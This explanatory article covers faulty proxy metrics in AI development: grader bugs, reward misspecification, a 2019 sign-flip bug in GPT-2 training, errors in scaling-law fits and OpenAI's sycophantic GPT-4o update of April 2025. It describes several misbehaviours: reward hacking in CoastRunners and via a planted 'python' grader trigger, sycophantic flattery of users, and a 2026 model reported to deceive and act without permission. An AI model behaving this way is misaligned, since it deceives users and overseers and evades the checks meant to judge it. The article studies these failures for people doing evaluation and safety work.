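# Buggy proxy metrics in AI development, and how their errors reach training and release decisions

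## Proxies, bugs and the decisions that rest on them

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of something they care about but can't easily measure. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) rely on proxies at almost every stage. They want a language model, a program that generates text, to be helpful and truthful, but they can't measure either quality directly. Instead they use scores such as the share of test questions the model answers correctly, the rate at which users press a thumbs-up button, or the rating a second model gives each answer. These scores help them choose training data, decide which version of a model to keep, and decide whether to release it to the public. An error in a score can therefore affect all of these decisions.

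Developers use proxies mainly because the qualities they care about take too much human work to measure. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives the examples of helpfulness and factual accuracy, which a person can judge only by checking an answer carefully. Training needs more of these judgments than people can supply. In an early OpenAI experiment, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, scored two million outputs in a training run but had at most 60,000 human judgments. They therefore used a reward model, a second network that learns from the human judgments to predict which output a person would prefer.

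Computing time sets a similar limit. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a medium-sized model trained by the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute that publishes its models in full. The main phase of training took about 47 days on up to 1,024 graphics processors. Comparing twenty data sets by training the full model on each would take about two and a half years on that cluster.

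### From raw data to release

A language model passes through roughly these steps before the public can use it. Companies differ in the details and often go back to repeat a step.

| Step | Usual measure | Decision it feeds |
|---|---|---|
| Data selection | Test scores of small models, one for each candidate data set | What the large model learns from |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Prediction error on held-back examples, or a small test | When to stop, which saved copy to keep |
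| Reinforcement learning | Reward signals | Which behaviour becomes more likely |
| Choice among versions | Benchmark scores | Which candidate goes forward |
| Offline evaluation | Scores on fixed tasks, safety tests, impressions of expert testers | Whether any user sees the model |
| A/B test | User ratings, preferences and usage | Whether everyone gets it |
| Release | All of the above, set against release thresholds | Launch, delay or launch with safeguards |

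Pretraining is the first stage, in which a model learns to predict a vast body of text. To choose that text, the Olmo 3 team (Ettinger and colleagues) trained small models on candidate mixtures and compared their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. Small models often do no better than chance on hard tasks, and noise can hide the differences between them. The team therefore pooled the scores of related tasks, devised substitute metrics for small models and dropped some of the noisiest tests. The substitute metrics are proxies for the ability of the small models, which are themselves proxies for the large one.

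An incidental setting can change the result of such a comparison. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 125 million parameters (its adjustable numbers) on two versions of one data set, the second with duplicates removed more strictly. At a lower learning rate, which is the size of each adjustment during training, the first version gave better results. A slightly higher rate reversed the ranking. They attribute this to each data set having its own best settings, so a comparison that fixes the settings for fairness partly measures how well those settings suit each data set. They also found that using a learning rate far below the usual one largely solved the problem. The small model's ranking of 23 data sets then agreed closely (a rank correlation above 0.95) with the ranking from a model with a billion parameters whose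 settings they had tuned to each set.

After pretraining, a model can continue any text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it to imitate chosen example answers written by people or earlier models. Developers often measure progress by validation loss, which is how badly the model predicts example answers held back from training. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) reports that this loss was a poor guide to performance for models that learn to act over several steps. In 10 of 11 runs, the loss was lowest after the first pass through the data, but the copy of the model that answered questions best always came from the third pass or later, so a team choosing by loss would usually have kept the wrong copy.

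The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL), where the measure acts on the model directly. The model produces attempts at a task, called rollouts. A grader, which may be a program, another model or a person, scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This score is called the reward signal. In mathematics and programming, the grader is often a program that compares the final answer with an answer key or runs the code against tests, and gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A general assistant needs several signals. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), those for ChatGPT cover correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the company's written rules of behaviour and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the finished model.

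Most teams do all this more than once. The Olmo 3 team ran each stage after pretraining several times with different settings. OpenAI's staff test many small adjustments separately and combine them into one candidate. That candidate goes through offline evaluation, a test on a fixed set of tasks before the model reaches users. OpenAI has such sets for mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and calls them a proxy for how useful the model will be. OpenAI also runs safety evaluations, which can block a launch, and experienced staff talk with the model to form an impression of it.

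If the results look good, an A/B test gives some users the new version and compares their behaviour with that of the other users. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired answers and patterns of use. Developers then decide whether to launch, and may tie that decision to a release threshold, a score or finding that determines whether a model may be released, or with which safeguards. Such findings stopped a release in September 2026, when OpenAI dropped the planned October debut of its model GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short in tests of whether a system follows human intent. The model deceived more than its predecessor had and pressed on with tasks without asking for permission, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. A decision to block or approve a release is only as sound as the tests behind it.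 Since one step's number often feeds the next step, an error in one can also affect later ones.

### Bugs and misspecifications

A proxy metric has a bug when it computes something other than what its builders intended. If it computes what they intended but that quantity is a poor stand-in for the goal, the metric is misspecified. Developers can fix a bug and keep the metric, but a misspecified metric needs a new design.

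CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of published research, had a bug in its grader that marked 96.12 wrong when the expected answer was 96.124991…. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that the company's model Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42%. A researcher then went through the tasks and found the rigid grading, along with ambiguous instructions and tasks whose results nobody could reproduce exactly. After repairs, and with a less restrictive scaffold (the software through which a model acts), the model scored 95%. The new scaffold accounts for an unknown part of that 53-point rise, so the rise overstates the effect of the bugs.

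The usual example of misspecification comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes a program that learned by reinforcement to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course and none for progress, but the researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The program found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, yet it scored on average 20% more than human players. The game counted the points correctly, so the fault was in the choice of points as the metric. Developers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the grader instead of doing the intended task.

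Real cases often mix misspecification with bugs. Ziegler and colleagues also trained a model to summarise news articles and Reddit posts, and paid labellers to pick the best of four summaries. The trained model copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. The researchers had told the labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and copying is the easiest way to be accurate. That part was misspecification. But the labellers also preferred a crude method, which simply copies the first three sentences, to summaries by human writers, and the researchers disagreed with them. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) explains that labellers in a hurry were checking whether a summary copied and, if it did, choosing it. The team had meant to collect judgments of quality but had partly collected judgments of whether a summary copied. That was a bug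 in the labelling process, not in the code.

Which word applies depends on what the builders intended, and they do not always write that down. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, discusses a mathematics grader that checks only the final answer, so it passes a student model that reaches the right number by faulty steps. Passing that output is an error if the builders wanted valid reasoning, but not if they wanted only right answers.

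### False passes and false fails

A false pass is a bad output that a grader accepts, and a false fail is a good output that it rejects. Researchers mostly call these "false positives" and "false negatives", as Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) do in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. The rejection of 96.12 was a false fail. As an example of false passes, Gupta and Joshi cite language-model judges that approved an answer consisting of a single colon.

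Graders differ in the kinds of errors they make. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of the correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of the correct answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones. Suppose such errors fall at random, and let *a* be the share of bad outputs that pass and *b* the share of good outputs that fail. A good output then receives an average reward of 1 − *b* and a bad one receives *a*. Reinforcement learning depends entirely on the gap between these averages, which the errors shrink from 1 to 1 − *a* − *b*. The gap is about 0.90 for the rule-based checker and about 0.50 for the language model. If it falls to zero, the score no longer helps distinguish good outputs from bad ones, and if it becomes negative, training favors the bad ones.

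Whether the errors are random matters more than how many there are. Gupta and Joshi cite two experiments that show this. Lv and colleagues reversed the marks on 40% of questions while training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and it still reached 72% on MATH-500, against 76% with clean marks (a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed when they reversed 30%). Egashira and colleagues planted a systematic fault in a grader for arithmetic tasks, so that the word "python" earned a pass. The model trained with this grader ended up getting 0.6% of the tasks right, against 85.6% with a clean grader. A random false fail withholds some credit that the model deserved, but a false pass that the model can reliably trigger becomes the easiest way to score, so training makes it more frequent.

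### One job under two names

Reward models, used in training, and evaluation metrics, used in testing, both take a piece of generated text and return a number for how good it is. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) argues that they are two forms of the same thing, and shows that research on them is largely separate, with fewer than 10% of citations crossing from one field to the other.

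The separation has drawbacks. One benchmark for reward models tests whether they can identify which of two translations human raters preferred, but its makers had not tried any existing translation metric on it. Gehrmann added one from 2022 that was far smaller than the language models tested. On hard English-to-Chinese examples, it was right 86% of the time, compared with 80% for the best language model. In the opposite direction it did much worse, at 59% against 77%, so it can't replace language models in general, but it was an obvious comparison to make. Graders built for either purpose can also share weaknesses, such as favouring long or confident answers regardless of their content.

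The same buggy grader can be used in training and in testing. In testing, a person reads the result and may notice an error, whereas in training the reward signal adjusts the model without anyone reading it. Gehrmann advises the two fields to share methods but never to let one tool replace the other, because a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure (Goodhart's law). A metric that has been used as the reward can therefore no longer give an independent check.

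Reinforcement learning can optimise a proxy much harder than selecting among a few outputs does, and the difference can be calculated. Suppose one draws *n* outputs from a model and keeps only the one with the highest proxy score. The usual measure of how far this shifts the distribution of outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over outputs from the new distribution, of the logarithm of how much more probable each has become. For the best of *n* the divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so the best of ten gives 1.4 units, called nats. With reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarisation, OpenAI could typically move a model about 10 nats from its starting point before true quality began to fall. Selection would need the best of some 60,000 outputs to move it as far. A faulty reward signal can therefore change a model's behaviour far more than the same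 fault in a test that picks among a handful of versions.

### The flipped sign of 2019

KL divergence was also at the centre of an early bug at OpenAI, small enough to work through in full. Ziegler and colleagues were training GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, to continue passages from books in a positive and happy way. Labellers chose the best of four continuations, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. Training then pushed GPT-2 to maximise, on average over its own outputs,

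R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

where x is the passage, y the continuation and r the reward model's score. The model in training gives the continuation the probability π, and the original GPT-2 gives it the probability ρ. The number β is positive and sets the strength of the second term, which averages out to β times the KL divergence between the two models. This is the KL penalty. It charges the model for drifting away from natural language into regions where the reward model's scores mean nothing. When the team trained without it, against an automatic scorer of positive sentiment, they got continuations such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

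The best possible model under this objective has π proportional to ρ·exp(r/β), which is each continuation's original probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. Moving r inside the logarithm turns the expression into −β · log( π / (ρ · exp(r/β)) ). Its average is, up to a constant, −β times the KL divergence between π and a distribution proportional to ρ·exp(r/β). This divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the average is highest when π equals that distribution.

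Three invented continuations of "Anna opened the kitchen door, and" make this concrete. All the numbers are made up, and β is 1.

| Continuation | ρ | r | π after correct training | Payoff for always writing it, whole expression negated | π after both flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "her sister ran up and hugged her." | 0.90 | +2 | 99.9% | −1.9 | 5.7% |
| A sexually explicit sentence in fluent English | 0.0999 | −3 | 0.07% | 5.3 | 94.3% |
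| "easily These sound easily door!" | 0.0001 | 0 | under 0.01% | 9.2 | under 0.01% |

While reorganising their code, the researchers introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. They describe the bug only in words, but they say such a flip would usually produce incoherent text, which fits a flip of the whole expression. Training would then maximise −r + β · log(π/ρ), so the penalty would become a bonus that grows as the model moves away from natural language. The model would score highest by always writing the one text with the largest −r + β · log(1/ρ), which in the example is the gibberish.

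With real text, improbability far outweighs the reward model's score unless β is tiny. GPT-2 was generating 24 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, so the least likely continuation has a probability of at most 1 in 50,257²⁴, which makes log(1/ρ) at least about 260. The team had scaled the reward to have a standard deviation of 1 on the original model's outputs.

That would have been an ordinary failure, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. The penalty's two flips cancelled out, so only the reward stayed reversed, and training maximised −r − β · log(π/ρ). By the same algebra as before, the optimum is now proportional to ρ·exp(−r/β), which favours text that is likely under the original model, weighted towards whatever people rate worst. In the table, the probability of the explicit sentence rises from 10% to 94%.

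The same thing happened in the real run. OpenAI had told labellers to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive continuations as strongly negative, even when the mood was cheerful. GPT-2 quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, even from innocent passages. OpenAI called the result "maximally bad output". More careful labelling would not have helped, because the objective was reversed, and a reward model that was better at recognising bad text would have steered GPT-2 towards it more accurately.

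The researchers were asleep while the model trained, and they noticed the problem only once the run had finished. Nothing in the training process checked the text, and the quantity that the program was maximising would have risen as expected. The researchers suggested a remedy based on the Andon cord, which workers on Toyota's assembly lines can pull to stop production. Any labeller who saw the output going wrong should be able to halt the training. The proposal suits this bug well, because anyone who read a single continuation could see that something had gone badly wrong. The bug dates from an early period, when one small team could train a model overnight and judge it by eye in the morning. Most of the faults that developers have documented since then produced outputs that looked normal or scores that looked good.

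## Scaling laws: small training runs that misjudged large ones

A company can usually afford to pretrain a very large language model only once. It knows roughly how much computing it can pay for and has to split that between a bigger model and more text. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token (a word or part of a word) that the model processes. This gives C ≈ 6ND, where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. With C fixed, doubling the model's size halves the amount of text it can be trained on.

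Developers choose the split using a scaling law, a curve fitted to many small training runs. They train models of several sizes on the same small budget and note which size reaches the lowest loss in predicting the next token. They repeat this for other budgets and plot the best size against the budget C on logarithmic axes. If the points lie on a straight line of slope *a*, the best size grows as Cᵃ, and the amount of training text must grow as C¹⁻ᵃ. Extending the line to the full budget gives the size of the large model. The small runs are the proxy, and an error in the slope causes a larger error in the predicted size the further the line is extended.

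### Two slopes

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, mainly at OpenAI, estimated the slope at about 0.73 in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), using models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters and estimated it at about 0.5.

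The difference between the two slopes has a large effect as compute grows. With 100 times more compute, the older law's slope of 0.73 means a model 100^0.73 ≈ 29 times larger, trained on 100^0.27 ≈ 3.5 times more text. The newer law's slope of 0.5 means 10 times the parameters and 10 times the text. Each hundredfold increase in compute therefore reduces the number of tokens per parameter by a factor of about eight under the older law, but leaves it unchanged under the newer one.

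Kaplan and colleagues concluded that "big models may be more important than big data", but they also published fairly serious caveats. They had no theory of when to trust their scaling laws, thought they might have failed to tune an important setting, and noticed that two of the laws contradicted each other at around a trillion parameters.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Evidence that its builders used the older law |
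|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | Its own paper |
| Jurassic-1 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | Later papers |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | Later papers |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 | Only its low ratio |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | Later papers |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | None: it tested the newer law |

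OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), credits the analysis by Kaplan's team for the decision to train much larger models on many fewer tokens than was usual. The analysis also influenced BLOOM, an open multilingual model with 176 billion parameters. In *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022), Le Scao, Wang and colleagues fitted a curve that agreed with Kaplan's and used it to estimate the best model size and number of training tokens.

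For the other models, the link to the 2020 law is an inference. Hoffmann's team wrote that many builders were following both the law and GPT-3's training set-up. A team that only copied GPT-3 would also have stopped near 300 billion tokens. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) lists more models as influenced by the law, but one of them, Megatron-LM, dates from 2019, before the law appeared.

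### Chinchilla against Gopher

DeepMind had already built Gopher, so it could test the new slope directly. The fits put the best model size for Gopher's compute budget at 40 to 70 billion parameters. The team trained a model at the top of that range, Chinchilla, with about the same compute as Gopher, a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. On 62 tasks from the BIG-bench collection, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%, and Chinchilla did worse on only four tasks. Because it is smaller, Chinchilla also takes much less compute to run.

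The comparison was not perfectly clean, because Hoffmann and colleagues had also changed the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), the way the model splits text into tokens, and the mix of data. They warned that using four times as much text makes it more likely that the training data will include test material. They also had only this one pair of large runs. Still, in a smaller trial at 10²¹ operations, a model sized by their law clearly outperformed one sized by Kaplan's. The prediction was also bold, because the largest budget in one of their main fits was about 190 times smaller than Gopher's.

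Other developers changed course quickly. BLOOM was already in training when the new law came out, so the team could no longer change the size of its large models. *BLOOM* (2022) reports that the team trained them on another 25 billion tokens instead. That was under 1% of the roughly 3.7 trillion tokens that a model of 175 billion parameters needs by Hoffmann's estimates. The financial news company Bloomberg was still planning its model, and *BloombergGPT* (2023) cites the Chinchilla laws as the basis for the model's size of 50 billion parameters.

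### Why the slopes differed

Hoffmann's team blamed the learning-rate schedule. Developers normally lower the learning rate over the planned length of a run, and the loss improves as the rate comes down. Kaplan's team planned its runs for about 130 billion tokens and measured the loss along the way. Five billion tokens into a run, a model still had a high learning rate and looked worse than it would have if its schedule had ended there. Hoffmann's team showed that such a mismatch raises the loss, but did not show that it changes the slope.

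Porian and colleagues tested this by reproducing the 2020 study and then correcting its problems one at a time. They did more than 900 training runs on two collections of web text, with models of 5 to 901 million parameters.

| Set-up (each row keeps the earlier repairs, except as noted) | Slope on OpenWebText2 | Slope on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| As in the 2020 study | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the computation in the last layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
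| Shorten the warm-up | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimiser to each model size, with no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The first row is higher than 0.73 because Kaplan's team measured a slope of 0.88, then calculated a correction for their fixed batch size (the amount of text per adjustment), which lowered it to 0.73.

The last layer of a language model turns its internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. This layer held 94% of the parameters that take part in the computation in the smallest of Porian's models, and 8% in the largest. Leaving it out greatly understates the compute that small models need, so they seem to be the best choice at low compute budgets, and the line relating the best model size to the budget becomes too steep.

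Warm-up is the opening phase of training, in which the learning rate rises from zero. In the 2020 study it lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. Small models on small budgets should have finished training before then, so completing the warm-up required extra text. That inflated the text requirement at small budgets and made it appear to grow slowly with compute. The fixed batch size also caused problems at small budgets, because a small model had time for only a few hundred weight updates.

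Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, offered a simpler explanation, that Kaplan's team had left embedding parameters out of its counts. The embedding is a table that gives each token in the vocabulary a list of numbers. Its size grows in proportion to the model's width, while the rest of the network grows with roughly the cube of the width, so the table holds most of the parameters in tiny models and a very small share in huge ones. On DeepMind's model designs, the two parts are equal at about 10 million parameters each. Working at first only from published figures, Pearce and Song used Chinchilla's loss formula to simulate models in Kaplan's size range, left out the embeddings, and got a slope of 0.74 or 0.78, depending on the version of the formula. They then trained five real models with fewer than five million parameters. These runs gave a slope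 of 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the embeddings.

The embedding and the last layer probably went uncounted for the same reason. Porian's team suggests that Kaplan's models used one matrix for both, so leaving it out of the parameter count also left out the last layer's computation. Looking up a token in the matrix takes almost no computation, but multiplying by the whole matrix at the output takes a lot.

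Two experiments are evidence against the learning-rate schedule being the cause. Porian's final set-up has no learning-rate decay and still gives a slope of about 0.5. Pearce and Song changed only the schedule, from Kaplan's method to Hoffmann's, and the slope rose from 0.46 to 0.49, but Hoffmann's explanation requires it to fall. Decay is worth having because it lowers the loss, but it has little effect on the best model size.

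The two papers still differ on how much of the gap between 0.73 and 0.50 each fault explains. Pearce and Song attribute most of it to the counting. In Porian's runs, which are much closer to the scale of the original study, correct counting alone still left the slope at 0.70. Some of the remaining difference comes from the batch size, which the 0.73 figure already accounts for; when Porian's team tuned the optimiser and left the other two faults in place, it got 0.72. It is less clear how much of the rest comes from the warm-up, because the main experiments in the two papers don't isolate its effect.

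All these faults are worst in the smallest models and fade as models grow, which is about the most harmful pattern of error for a fitted line. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) calculates how an error in one small run affects an extrapolation and finds that errors at the ends of the fitted range do the most damage. The same algebra applies to model sizes. Suppose a team finds the best model size at five budgets, each ten times the last, and projects to a budget 100 times the largest. If the size found at the smallest budget is half what it should be, the slope rises by 0.06 and the projected model is 1.5 times the correct size. The same mistake at the middle budget does not change the slope and makes the projected model 13% too small.

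Kaplan's team excluded the embeddings on purpose, because the losses of shallow and deep models then fell on a single curve. They did not intend to distort the compute count, so this was a bug, and the fit did not give the best model size for a given amount of compute. The bug was hard to see because a second error hid it. Porian and colleagues found that poor tuning made the small models' losses look too high while the missing layer made their compute look too low. The two errors nearly cancelled in the curve of loss against compute, so the curve looked right even though the model sizes read from the same runs were wrong.

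### An error in the correction

Hoffmann's team had estimated the slope in three ways. The first took the lowest loss at each level of compute across all training curves and gave 0.50. The second fixed nine budgets, fitted a parabola of loss against model size at each, and gave 0.49. The third fitted one formula to all the runs:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that no model could get below, the second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited training text. Substituting D = C/(6N) and minimizing the loss gives αA/N^α = βB/D^β, so the best N grows as C to the power β/(α + β). This method gave an exponent of 0.46.

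Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that their third estimate favoured smaller models than the other two. They attributed this to a slight bend in the data and to the way the fit discounted low-budget runs. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, fitted the same formula again using 240 runs. They recovered the data from the position and colour of each dot in a figure from the original paper.

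| | E | A | α | B | β | Slope | Best tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original fit | 1.693 | 406 | 0.339 | 411 | 0.285 | 0.46 | about 70 |
| New fit | 1.817 | 482 | 0.348 | 2,085 | 0.366 | 0.51 | about 20 |

The original constants did not fit the data they came from, and their stated uncertainty was implausibly small. Hoffmann's team gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the slope. Epoch estimated that a range that narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, and the team probably ran fewer than 500.

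The DeepMind team confirmed the cause. The fitting program adjusts the constants step by step to reduce the total mismatch between formula and data, and stops when the improvements become negligible. The team had averaged the mismatch over all runs instead of adding it up. Averaging over 400 runs makes each improvement 400 times smaller, so the program stopped long before it reached the best constants. The uncertainty estimate came from repeating the fit on random subsets of the data, and those fits agreed so well because they also stopped early, near their starting point. Slips like this are easy to miss because the code runs without an error message and returns reasonable-looking numbers. A fitting error also got into METR's time horizon, a measure of AI capability.

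The paper printed β as 0.28, but comments in its source file gave 0.2849. At 100 billion tokens, this rounding alone inflates the third term by about 13%, and it accounts for most of the visible misfit.

The correction strengthened the paper's main conclusion, since all three methods now agree on a slope near 0.5. For Gopher's budget, the original third fit put the best size at 40 billion parameters. The new constants put it slightly above 70 billion, almost exactly the size of the model DeepMind had built. The corrected formula also suggests that following the older law wasted roughly half of Gopher's compute, since a well-proportioned model could have reached the loss it predicts for Gopher with about half as much.

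There is no comparable record of a large model built at the wrong size because of the fitting error. Chinchilla's size agrees with the first two methods, and Bloomberg's team says it based its model's size on those two. The documented influence is on research that used the published constants. Besiroglu and colleagues point to theoretical work on why scaling laws exist and to calculations of how to divide compute between training and use.

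### How reliable the fits are now

The slope of about 0.5 has held up. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) changed the inputs to the Chinchilla analysis in several ways and found that its guidance still held. A re-fit in *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) gave slopes of 0.52 for parameters and 0.48 for tokens.

The best size for a very large model is much less certain. Epoch's corrected fit is compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter at 10²⁶ operations, so the best model could have anywhere from 650 billion to 2 trillion parameters. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) treats this as a general problem, in which many different curves match the same small runs almost equally well but diverge at larger scales. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that the fitted constants nearly always depend on which range of runs the analyst includes.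 It also found that Chinchilla's formula matched the data 30 to 40 times worse than neural networks and similar flexible methods, though a flexible curve that follows the measured points closely can still be wrong beyond them.

A forecast's likely error depends on how far it extrapolates and on which small runs are used for the fit. In one comparison in *Skaling* (2026), the error of Chinchilla's formula was about three times as large far outside the fitted range as inside it. That distant error quadrupled when the formula was fitted to only a sparser, L-shaped subset of the runs. A new formula cut this larger error to about a sixth, but it barely improved the distant forecasts when fitted to the full set of runs. The method can work very well over distances much shorter than the 190-fold jump to Chinchilla. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*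 (2026) describes a training run with eight times the compute of the largest fitted one, and its loss landed on the predicted curve.

When Porian's team tuned the settings for every model size, the lowest loss at each compute budget followed a smooth curve that predicted larger runs well. Curves fitted to the faulty set-ups predicted them poorly. A developer can therefore check for such faults before committing the full budget, by leaving the largest of the small runs out of the fit and seeing whether the others predict it.

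Many developers no longer aim for the Chinchilla ratio. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) notes that the Allen Institute trained OLMo-7B on 17.5 times as many tokens as the ratio implies, and that Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on more than 10 times as many. The law gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute, but it leaves out the compute needed to run the model afterwards, which is lower for a small model. For a company with many users, the law therefore optimizes the wrong quantity, and estimating its slope more accurately would not fix that.

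## GPT-4o in April 2025: user ratings in training and in the launch decision

In April 2025 OpenAI also optimised for the wrong quantity, its users' approval. An update made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered people and agreed with them when it should have corrected them. It also reinforced their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, and on 2 May it published an account of how it had trained and approved the model.

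The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour the more agreeable answer. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and did not give the weights of the reward signals.

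### How changes that look good alone can fail together

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and the model can give a candid answer or a flattering one. The primary reward signal has a weight of 1 and scores the candid answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5. Two new signals each have a weight of 0.5. The first, user ratings, scores the candid answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. The second rewards answers that fit what the model remembers about the user, and scores them 0.5 and 0.8. OpenAI has not said that memory had its own reward signal.

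| Signals in the reward | Candid answer | Flattering answer | Lead of the candid answer | Share of flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary only | 0.80 | 0.50 | +0.30 | 0.2% |
| Primary and ratings | 1.05 | 0.95 | +0.10 | 12% |
| Primary and memory | 1.05 | 0.90 | +0.15 | 5% |
| All three | 1.30 | 1.35 | −0.05 | 73% |

The last column uses the formula for the best possible model from the GPT-2 example, with β at 0.05, and assumes that the model gave both answers equally often before training. With either change alone, the model still gives the candid answer most of the time, so that is what a team testing the changes separately would see. With both changes, it usually gives the flattering answer. The primary signal's weight is unchanged, but its share of the total weight has fallen to half. OpenAI also evaluated the combined model, but only a test for flattery would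 have shown the jump.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the reward weights Meta used in a similar experiment. Meta trained a reward model to predict whether users of its Meta AI chatbot would put a heart on an answer, which they do for about 0.1% of messages. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while the weight for hearts was set to 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each signal scored its own set of prompts, so the scores were never added together for a single answer, but the trade-off was the same. At a weight of 0.1, users gave 9.7% more hearts in a live trial and the helpfulness score fell by 4%. At 0.3, they gave 28% more hearts and helpfulness fell by 16%.

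The version with the highest weight also began to say goodbye for no reason. Users often give a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. OpenAI later found a similar verbal habit in its GPT-5 models, caused by a style reward that lasted longer than the feature it was made for.

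Memory may have increased sycophancy independently of the reward, because it changes what the model reads before it answers. OpenAI had seen this happen in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) have since provided some evidence in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They tested 14 models and found that placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points.

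### The checks before launch

OpenAI's offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. But none of the evaluations it required before a launch tracked sycophancy, even though its written rules for the model discourage it. Such a test was feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022 (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*).

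OpenAI's safety evaluations mostly tested for direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also checked answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. Neither check covered a user who asks in good faith about a bad business idea and gets an enthusiastic reply. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but used those tests more to track overall progress than to block a release.

Some of the staff who talked with the model before launch said that its behaviour felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some worried more about the change in tone and style. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *The New York Times*, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the candidate, which staff called HH, too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Three employees told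 them that the team had set up a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss the model's sycophancy.

In the A/B test, users preferred HH's answers to those of the handful of other candidates and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI had to weigh this result and good test scores against the impressions of a few experts. It decided to launch because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was the wrong call.

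### Release and rollback

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. ChatGPT then had about 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter account of the episode. People complained right away. One user asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential.

OpenAI monitored early usage over the weekend and by Sunday had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions given to the model before a conversation, to quickly reduce the worst of the behaviour. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

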